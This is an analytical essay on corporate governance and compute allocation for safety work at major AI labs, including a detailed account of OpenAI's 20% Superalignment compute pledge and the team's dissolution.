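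An officer's power to halt a run also depends on what the rules require. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that the third version of the policy drops Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a rigid rule can force a company to stop over something trivial. But an officer who wants to halt a run is in a stronger position if a rule requires it than if the case rests on personal judgement, which the chief executive can dispute.

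### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind does not have its own shareholders or an independent board. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab is now part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes together. Much less is publicly known about authority inside the lab than inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

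DeepMind's leaders sought more independence from Google. The magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that an agreement from the time of the sale would put an ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence the lab created. Neither company published the agreement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the lab's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, such as the kind nonprofits use, and that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives was to oversee the lab's work instead. This dispute is better evidence of who held authority than a charter would be, because the two sides wanted different things and Google got its way.

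In April 2025 the lab described its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from much more capable future systems. Under the lab's 2025 safety framework, governance bodies such as these approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning threshold, which gives them some power to delay a release. But these are management's own committees, and management can presumably change them. Ibrahim and Legg may well influence budgets through their senior posts, though the published descriptions don't give either council the power to allocate chips.

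### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting rights, according to Webull. He can therefore elect the board on his own. SpaceX also has shares with unequal votes, and its stock-market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Both men are also chief executives, so they can direct spending as well as shape the board that supervises it. An Anthropic founder needs agreement from three of the other six founders to use the Class F share as he or she wishes, whereas Zuckerberg needs no one else's agreement.

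Outside shareholders can do little against this kind of control. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Children's safety on social media is a different problem from catastrophic risk, but investors who wanted more money for AI safety work would face the same majority.

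Zuckerberg holds 60% of the votes at Meta, but we can't infer from that how its research teams share their chips. He could decide that himself or leave it to a head of research he trusts, and his time is limited. Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, has even less time for each decision. Any internal safety body at either founder's AI company operates with his permission, but someone not named in any governing document may control compute day to day.

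### Do the documents ever give a safety body a budget?

| Body | Appoint people | Stop a run or release | Allocate resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes all the company's directors | Through its Safety and Security Committee | Can claim staff and resources for the Foundation's own work |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No | Can halt releases; less clear for training runs | No budget, but can require safety measures that cost compute |
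| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | Advises; executives decide | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Only through the directors | Only through the directors |
| Anthropic's co-founders, through Class F | Decisive vote on the other directors | Not through the share | Not through the share |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | No | Approves training and deployment (2024 policy) | Duty to see that work under the policy has enough resources; no set amount |
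| Google DeepMind's safety councils | None published | Approve plans for models that reach warning thresholds (2025) | None published |
| Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at SpaceX | Dominant vote on directors | As chief executive | As chief executive |

As expected, governing documents mostly grant powers to appoint or to stop, and seldom a budget. No body whose main job is safety has a fixed share of compute, or a sum of money that executives can't reduce. Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum is an exception, because the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what the company must supply. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duty is a partial exception. The founders of Meta and SpaceX can allocate whatever they like, but that power comes from their control of the whole company.

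The gaps follow from company law. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and boards leave most of this work to the chief executive. Management therefore decides how to divide up chips unless a clause in the governing documents gives a safety committee that power.

The public documents may still understate how much safety leaders control. Attorneys general and investors want to know who can sell the company or remove its directors, so the agreements and filings written for them focus on those powers. A company's internal rules might let its head of safety spend $50 million without anyone's approval, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

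### Whether the power to stop can secure chips

Defenders of the current arrangements can reply that a safety body doesn't need a budget if it can credibly hold up a release, because managers will pay for whatever tests it demands. The sums make this plausible. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by just 1%, a week's delay would cost about $13 million in sales, roughly six times the cost of the 30-day experiment described earlier. A sensible manager who expects the safety officer to hold the model until the results are in would therefore start the experiment a month before launch.

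This works only if the officer knows which experiment to ask for and is willing to delay the model over it, and if the result bears on the release decision. Long-range research doesn't bear on that decision, and the bargaining might even hurt it if managers take chips from long-range researchers to run a compulsory test.

A body that can require safety measures can influence compute allocation more directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If the Safety and Security Committee made monitoring on that scale a condition of release, it would in effect direct a large amount of compute without reviewing a budget. But there is no public evidence that the committee ordered this monitoring. OpenAI introduced it after a damaging public incident, and executives might have done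 so even without a committee.

Kolter's testimony about requests for more data is probably the best sign of indirect influence so far. OpenAI had to produce the data, which takes staff time and perhaps chips. But he spoke only of delays, and the company may have met the requests by having its existing safety staff work longer.

Dated requests for compute would be better evidence. They should show shorter waits for compulsory tests, and a testing team's allocation rising after a formal delay as managers try to avoid another. The records would also need to show where the extra compute came from. If it came from product training, the reviewer moved resources towards safety, but if it came from another safety project, the reviewer only changed which safety work got done.

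## How executives describe the division of compute

Most of what outsiders know about how companies divide their compute comes from executives talking to podcasters, journalists and investors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the most detailed account in October 2025. Leaders at Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have said much less.

### OpenAI's process in 2025

In an interview that Business Insider reported, Brockman told the podcaster Matthew Berman that dividing chips at OpenAI involved "pain and suffering". Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the product business, decided how to split the chips between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share. A small team handled later changes. If a researcher brought a new project, someone on the team would look for chips to reassign from projects that were winding down.

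OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed their compute priorities with two investors in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Chen talked about ranking 300 projects in a lab of about 500 people in the podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to rank all the projects, but nobody can know 300 projects well, so for many of them he must rely on what the people running them tell him.

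Safety had no separate share of compute in Brockman's account. Safety experiments presumably used compute from the research share, while ChatGPT's filters and monitors probably used the product share.

A safety team in this position can lose chips through a decision that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that research gets 60% of OpenAI's compute and safety gets a tenth of that, or 6% of the total. If Altman moves ten percentage points from research to products, safety drops to 5% of the total without anyone having discussed it. To restore the 6%, Pachocki and Chen would have to give safety 12% of a smaller research budget while every other research team is also losing chips.

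None of the four executives in this chain had a safety title, whereas Simo was there to argue for products at the top. Some of them may still have cared about safety. Pachocki called for an industry slowdown in September 2026, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). A safety team may do better with a sympathetic chief scientist than with a safety officer who has no chips to allocate, but we can't infer from Pachocki's views on the pace of AI how he divides the research budget.

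### What executives leave out

Executives know how compute is divided because they run the process. They also have reasons to make it sound fair and generous, since researchers choose employers partly by how much compute they can expect, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. Brockman was candid about how unpleasant the decisions are and explained how OpenAI makes them, but he didn't name a project that lost out on compute.

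Accounts of refused compute requests tend to come from people below executive level. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that in recent months, researchers who didn't work on large language models had often received no credits, or too few to validate their research. Chen replied that long-term research still got most of OpenAI's compute.

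Chen and his critics could both be right, because a large research budget can still leave particular researchers with nothing. Chen's "long-term research" also covers much more than safety work, including building an automated researcher, which is mainly a capability goal. The complaints are weak evidence about safety work too, because most of OpenAI's safety research concerns language models and these researchers worked on other subjects. Fortune (2024) has more relevant evidence from half a dozen sources, who said the Superalignment team never received the compute it was promised. Fortune also reported that OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, so a team with enough chips one quarter couldn't count on having them the next.

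Brockman made a vaguer claim in September 2026, while promoting the new Astra model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but gave no figure. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, so even 1% would be more than 1,000, enough for the month-long experiment described earlier. "Alignment" may also include training that makes the model better at following customers' instructions.

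In the same interview he did give a figure for staff, saying that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. That work protects the company against hackers and only partly overlaps with safety work, but the move shows that OpenAI's leaders can shift resources quickly when they decide something is urgent.

### How Brockman came to run most of OpenAI

Brockman did not include himself among the people who set the main split of compute in 2025, when his job was to obtain the chips. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, called him OpenAI's "builder-in-chief" because he was helping to carry out Altman's plans for data centres.

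Brockman's responsibilities grew as other executives left. Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, and Brockman was to lead products in her absence, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap’s role as AGI chief steps away*. In May he formally took over product strategy while remaining in charge of infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team*. Simo left in July, and PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) confirmed that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business.

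In August OpenAI lost Brad Lightcap, its former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who had taken on some of Lightcap's duties. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who saw these exits as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Hayden Field, a reporter interviewed for The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, didn't think Brockman had planned to gather so much power. But by then Brockman was in effect running the company day to day, while Altman focused on its direction and stock-market listing.

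| Decision | Who made it in 2025 | Who makes it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips to obtain | Brockman led the build-out | Brockman still oversees infrastructure |
| Research or products | Altman and Simo | Probably Altman and Brockman; OpenAI has not announced a replacement for Simo in this decision |
| Which research | Pachocki and Chen | Pachocki was still chief scientist in September; Chen was still answering for research in February |
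| Moves between projects | A small team | No announced change |

Brockman is responsible both for OpenAI's supply of chips and for the products that compete with research for those chips. According to The Verge, researchers sometimes complain that they get too little compute, while the product side says it needs all of it. OpenAI's approaching stock market listing gives Brockman a strong reason to favour whatever brings in revenue.

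But Brockman has also defended taking chips away from a well-known product. OpenAI closed its Sora video generator in March, and he told Stratechery that the company could not give it priority when compute was so short. It is unclear from the interview whether the chips went to research or to other products.

How safety teams ask for chips has also changed. Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI's head of safety left in July and that an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over the role. This could help a safety team with ordinary requests, because its boss can now shift chips from another research team without negotiating with a colleague. But it could hurt the team in a shortage, because the same boss also has to deliver the next model and nobody at that level has safety as their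 only job.

*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute that Brockman lost to his own staff, so even he can't impose every decision. Researchers who can do that have some authority, whatever their formal position. That authority would be harder to use over a compute budget, since most employees never see how much each team asked for.

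### Anthropic

Anthropic has published an estimate of its safety share but has not explained who sets that share, or who assigns chips to its Alignment and Interpretability teams. The obvious candidates are Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Rahul Patil is another possibility. When Anthropic hired him as chief technology officer in October 2025, TechCrunch reported that he would oversee compute and infrastructure and report to Daniela Amodei, but his role may not include deciding which teams use the chips.

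Anthropic's leaders have been more open about how much compute to buy. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for growth that arrived a year late. This is a good reason for caution, but that caution affects every team. If Amodei orders too little, Anthropic's safety researchers share a smaller pool, even if he wanted to give them more.

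The interpretability researchers have indirectly shown that somebody limits their compute. In May 2024 they published a method for finding "features", patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They found millions, but warned that finding all of them with the same method would take far more compute than training the model had. No company would approve that, so somebody decided how far the search should go. It may well have been the researchers themselves, who could have expected better returns from improving the method.

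Safety researchers at Anthropic probably go through fewer people to reach those who control compute than their counterparts at OpenAI do. Kaplan has been both Anthropic's chief science officer and its officer for the Responsible Scaling Policy, so one person has held senior posts in both research and safety. This is an inference from his posts, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed or corrected it.

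### Google DeepMind's place in the queue at Alphabet

At Alphabet, safety researchers are one step further from the main decision. Demis Hassabis at DeepMind, Thomas Kurian at Google Cloud and the executives who run Search and YouTube all answer to Sundar Pichai, so he has to settle any dispute over chips that they can't settle themselves. Alphabet has not published how he does this. Amin Vahdat, whom Google made chief technologist for AI infrastructure in late 2025, also reports to Pichai, according to Semafor.

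Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, told investors in February 2026 that just over half of the company's machine-learning compute that year would go to the cloud business. DeepMind's research therefore had to share the rest with Search, YouTube and advertising. Investors are mainly interested in the cloud because it brings in revenue, and Ashkenazi did not give separate figures for DeepMind or its safety teams.

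Some of those cloud chips go to DeepMind's rivals. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips. The deal makes commercial sense for Google, which earns money from it and owns part of Anthropic. But DeepMind can't run its alignment experiments on chips that Anthropic is using for its own.

Former insiders have described an older system at Google Brain, the research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, in which researchers received credits to spend on chips. David Luan, who worked at both OpenAI and Google, recalled in a 2024 podcast that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research for years, has said he wrote a memo calling it stupid to split people and compute among separate groups, and the merger and the Gemini models followed.

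Credits would let a safety researcher run a small experiment without convincing a vice-president that it mattered, but she would struggle to run a large one. Under central allocation, she could easily get compute for a large experiment if the person in charge liked it, but would have nowhere else to get compute if he didn't. Luan and Dean both wanted bigger training runs, so neither had much reason to dwell on what small projects lost.

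### Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg promised in July 2025 that Meta's new superintelligence lab would have more compute per researcher than any other company. He was recruiting at the time, and an average doesn't show how evenly the lab shares its chips. That October, he told investors that Meta's apps and advertising business were starved of compute, which is more informative because it was less flattering. If that was accurate, he was willing to keep the company's main source of profit short of chips while he built up the lab.

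In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg created a group called Meta Compute, under Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross, to plan and build capacity. The group obtains Meta's chips, but Meta has not explained who divides them inside the lab, or whether safety researchers have their own budget.

The evidence about Elon Musk is better than an interview because it comes from emails that staff at the chipmaker Nvidia wrote for their own use. In the emails, which CNBC obtained, they discussed his instruction to send 12,000 chips meant for Tesla to his social media company X, which was closely tied to xAI. Musk answered in June 2024 that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He may have been right, but the episode still shows one man moving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars between companies with different shareholders.

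SpaceX's AI unit now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic, a rival. Its own researchers can't use those chips, so someone, probably Musk given his position, decided that the rental income was worth more than further experiments. SpaceX has not published how its AI unit divides the remaining chips, or how many go to safety.

### What suppliers and parent companies can decide

Epoch AI estimates that a handful of cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI chips, and that Google owns the most. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, whereas DeepMind and Meta's lab get a share of their parent companies' chips.

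A supplier controls how many chips it offers, when they arrive and what they cost. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for all its cloud computing until January 2025, when Microsoft instead accepted the right to match any rival's offer of new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within days, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

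Suppliers also have to divide compute between their customers and their own work. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that the company's cloud business would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the new chips from the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research. OpenAI's leaders can't overrule a choice like that, but they can sign up more suppliers. They are also designing their own chip, Jalapeño, though Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI still needs Nvidia.

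Suppliers have little say over how AI companies use the compute they rent. Microsoft can count the chips OpenAI rents, but it doesn't choose which OpenAI team uses them, and a safety experiment probably looks to Microsoft much like any other training job. A supplier that wanted more safety work could write a minimum amount of compute for it into the contract. No such clause is public, and a cloud company competing for a customer this large has little reason to ask for one.

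A parent company has more control over a lab's compute than a supplier does. Pichai could halve DeepMind's chips next quarter without breaking a contract, and Hassabis could only object. Pichai could also order DeepMind to use a fixed share of its chips for safety, which Microsoft couldn't order OpenAI to do. But Alphabet and Meta make large profits from advertising, so their labs are less likely to lose everything if an investor or landlord pulls out.

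Rented capacity can disappear faster. If SpaceX cancelled its deal with Anthropic in 2027, Anthropic's executives would have only the 90-day notice period to decide which work to cut. With customers waiting and a model in training, research with no deadline would be the easiest to postpone.

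## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new safety research team called Superalignment and appeared to promise it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Executives at these companies usually avoid giving a public figure for safety compute. By May 2024 OpenAI had dissolved the team, and people who knew its work were telling reporters that it had never received anything close to that share. The dispute has a more detailed public record than any other over safety compute at the five companies, though most of the detail comes from people on the team's side.

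### Two versions of one promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise twice. It first says that OpenAI is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". It later dedicates the 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI much smarter than humans to do what people intend. The later passage calls the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and adds that many other teams will contribute. The first statement alone suggests that the compute belonged to the team, but the later passage could be read as promising the team no particular amount.

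Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, used both versions of the promise in one sentence that July, when he said OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence" (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast more clearly that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", because another group might take one of the team's methods and use most of the chips to scale it up. He also defined "secured" as everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered.

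Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than it had. A South China Morning Post headline said the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Wiblin introduced his podcast interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. OpenAI's compute was growing every year, so a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 would be a much smaller share of what it had in 2026. When a podcast listener raised this objection, Leike replied that the promise should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase.

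### What the team wanted the chips for

Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its nonprofit's board. Leike had been head of alignment since 2021. He told Filan that Superalignment continued the half of an older alignment group that studied problems AI systems did not have yet. The other half had worked on GPT-4. After ChatGPT's success, that kind of work spread to other teams and grew into a project of more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends heavily on whether their compute counts towards the 20%.

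The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, check that it could be trusted, and set it to work on aligning smarter systems. Leike wanted to solve the whole problem by mid-2027. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and doing the same for the largest models would take far more compute. Once an automated researcher existed, the team would want to run it on as many chips as it could get. Leike told Wiblin he was fairly confident that if the team used up the 20% and had a good plan for using more, it would get more.

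Altman talked about endowing a prize for alignment research before he came to favor an in-house team in the spring of 2023, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of him in The New Yorker, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Leike told the magazine that the compute promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI benefited as soon as it announced the promise, whether or not it ever supplied the compute.

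### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report that drew on half a dozen unnamed sources, is the main account of the next ten months. The team got its chips through OpenAI's quarterly budget, and its allocation was always far below 20%. Between budget meetings, it could ask for more, known as flex compute, but the sources said higher-ups routinely rejected its requests.

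Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. The sources said that others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. McGrew may have argued for the team and lost, so the fact that he delivered the decisions does not show that he made them.

Some of the sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, and others because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity for criticising it. People who take that risk probably feel strongly, and staff who thought the allocation was fair had less reason to talk to a reporter. But other accounts agree with what the sources said. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a timeline of the events of May 2024, quotes a TechCrunch report in which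 someone on the team said that OpenAI often denied requests for compute and that this stopped the team from doing its work. That person could also be one of Fortune's half-dozen sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

Two people made similar complaints on the record. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee that both of the team's leaders and many of its most important members quit after "struggling to get the resources they needed". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) gives no figures. Leike's "sometimes" is also milder than Fortune's "routinely", though he was writing under his own name in the week he left.

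None of these accounts include how often OpenAI refused other teams. A company that lets researchers request spare chips has to turn many of them away, especially when chips are short. If executives rejected most requests from every team, the Superalignment team suffered from a general shortage, and its complaint is that a public promise should have protected it. It would be much stronger evidence that executives ranked the team's work low if they rejected its requests far more often than those of other teams.

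In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said that the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

### Sutskever as the team's advocate

In November 2023 Sutskever voted for the board's short-lived dismissal of Altman. He then left the board and, according to Kahn's sources, never returned to work, although he remained an employee until the following May. According to some reports, he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

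Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after the board crisis. This is consistent with the research on university budgets, where departments did better when they were represented in budget decisions. Leike's posts also fit the sources' account, because he wrote of "the past few months".

One source disagreed and said the shortage had plagued the team from the start. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since the team could have been short of chips in July and shorter still in January. But if that source is right about the early months, the board crisis can't be the main explanation. It would also mean that OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder and board member, spent those months failing to get chips the company had publicly promised, which would suggest that his advocacy helped less than his colleagues thought.

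Even if the shortage did get worse in the winter, Sutskever's absence may not have been the cause. Other teams at OpenAI could have needed more chips at the same time, or executives could have grown more suspicious of a team whose leader had tried to remove their boss. The team's quarterly compute allocations would help to separate these explanations, but no one has published them.

### The team's end in May 2024

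Leike announced his resignation on May 17, 2024, days after Sutskever announced his. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

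Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described the reorganization as folding the researchers into its broader research arm. There is a reasonable case for this, since a safety researcher in a group that trains models can use that group's chips without having to win a separate allocation from a vice president. But the change also removed the only budget that could have been compared with the promise. Once the researchers and their experiments were spread across other teams, even an insider would have had trouble adding up how much compute they used.

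Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing of rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. In companies, long-range research often loses ground to work that the next release needs, even when nobody is hostile to safety.

### One or two percent, on the oldest chips

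Fortune's sources said that the team's share never came close to 20%. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

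A team with older chips has a smaller share of a company's computing power than of its chips. If an old chip does a third as much work per hour as a new one, a team with 2% of the chips, all of them old, would have only about 0.7% of the computing power when everyone else has new ones. It isn't clear whether the four sources were counting chips or computing power.

Even 1% was a lot of compute. The New Yorker estimated that the promised 20% might be worth more than a billion dollars, which would make each percentage point worth more than $50 million. That is generous for 25 people by the standards of a university laboratory. But the team's share was only a tenth to a twentieth of what OpenAI had announced, and the team had planned its research around the announcement.

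The investigation also reports that Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The surviving account is second-hand and brief. If it is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later explanations that other teams were using the compute and that most of it would come in 2027. If Murati had believed either explanation, she could have given it to Leike, but by this account she didn't.

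### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that the team never had a clear measure of the 20%. Nobody told its members whether to expect 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and then most of the compute in the fourth year.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in 2023, and its yearly compute then triples each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. These numbers are invented and exclude the chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If the team used 1% to 2% of the company's compute in the first year, it used 1 to 2 units.

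| Reading of "20%" | Units owed in each of the four years | Share of each year's total | Would 1 or 2 units in the first year break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 20% throughout | Yes |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 6.7%, 2.2%, 0.7% | Yes |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, spread evenly over four years | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5%, 1.7%, 0.6%, 0.2% | Yes |
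| A fifth of the 2023 amount, mostly in the fourth year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1%, 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.6% | No |

The team would get 800 units of compute over four years under the most generous reading and 20 under either of the two least generous, so people who believed in "the 20% promise" could have expected amounts that differed by a factor of 40. Twenty units are 0.5% of the company's total compute over that period.

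All of the reporting is hard to reconcile with either reading that requires 20 units in the first year. The evidence against an even spread is less clear. Fortune's evidence doesn't rule it out, because a team that received 5 units a year would also truthfully say it never got close to 20. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% contradicts an even spread if it refers to the company's compute in 2023. If the sources meant a later total of 300 units, 2% would be 6 units a year, slightly more than an even spread requires.

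Only the back-loaded reading, in which most of the compute would have arrived in the fourth year, fits the evidence comfortably. Starting with few chips and ending with many could have been sensible. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at large scale, and he told Filan that he expected the team to search for techniques in the first two years and do mostly engineering after that. But the team asked for more chips in its first year than it got, so it evidently had uses for them. OpenAI also dissolved the team more than two years before the fourth year would have begun.

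By the fourth year of the example, keeping the promise would take little of the company's compute. If the company ran all its chips on the problem, it would use up the full 20 units in less than three days.

All four rows assume that the whole 20% was for the Superalignment team. If compute for other teams' work on superintelligence also counts, the team's share alone can't show that OpenAI broke the promise on any reading, because the missing units might have gone to those other teams.

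### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", but the senators left out that phrase, so their question described a larger promise than the one the company had made.

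Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by letter on July 31. NDTV (2024) reports that he said OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. The letter again limited the promise to compute that OpenAI "had secured". It also said the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. It gave no figure for the compute OpenAI had used so far.

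Altman renewed the pledge on X the next day, writing that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. Taken literally, this promises much more compute than the original pledge, because it covers all of OpenAI's compute and sets a minimum. But he presented it as what OpenAI had said the previous July, so he probably didn't mean to enlarge the pledge.

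OpenAI has a fair point that it promised the compute to a problem rather than to the team. The longer version of the 2023 promise was worded that way, and Leike said the same in public within weeks, when he had no reason to defend the company. Critics who say OpenAI invented this distinction in 2024 are wrong on that point.

The letter's other change is harder to defend. It broadened the 2023 promise from aligning superintelligence to safety in general. In the original announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias. Leike also told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, and monitoring for abuse were part of the ChatGPT product work. If the promise came to 20 units of compute, OpenAI could keep the letter's version by spending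 18 on filters for ChatGPT and 2 on research into superintelligence, though that would be only a tenth of what it promised in the announcement.

The broad wording could also let OpenAI reach 20% by counting safety-adjacent projects, without any new research on superintelligence. More than a hundred people at OpenAI were already working on what Leike's old group had called practical alignment, much of which made ChatGPT a better product. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI described significant investments in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, which a company could also call safety efforts. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

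OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting since then. Brockman gave no number when he remarked in September 2026 on how much compute goes into safety and alignment. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish an accounting. To be useful, it would have to state how much compute the company had secured by July 2023 and which projects it counted toward the 20%.

### Who decided

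Leike and Sutskever had about as much formal standing as leaders of a safety team could hope for. Leike was head of alignment, and Sutskever was still chief scientist when he announced his departure. According to Brockman's 2025 account, the chief scientist helps divide the research compute. OpenAI had also publicly promised their team 20% of its compute. But they had to apply for chips each quarter like everyone else, and when they asked for more, McGrew relayed refusals that Murati and others had reportedly helped decide.

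The public record doesn't show who drafted or approved the quarterly budget. Altman could presumably have reversed the refusals, but none of the accounts establish whether the team appealed to him or what he said. If the sources are right, senior executives with many other teams to supply had the real authority over the team's chips.

The promise gave the team little leverage over OpenAI. The company made it in a blog post that didn't specify an amount in chip-hours or a schedule, and no outside body could demand delivery. Sutskever's board seat didn't give him control over chips either. Leike's remaining option was to leave and explain why in public. When he did, he brought the shortage to the senators' attention, but by then the team no longer existed.

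This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Executives may have made the promise sincerely, found a few months later that they didn't have enough chips for everything, and judged the team's experiments less urgent than other work. They may have been right about some of them. The team would still have learned that its share depended on a judgement somebody else made every quarter.

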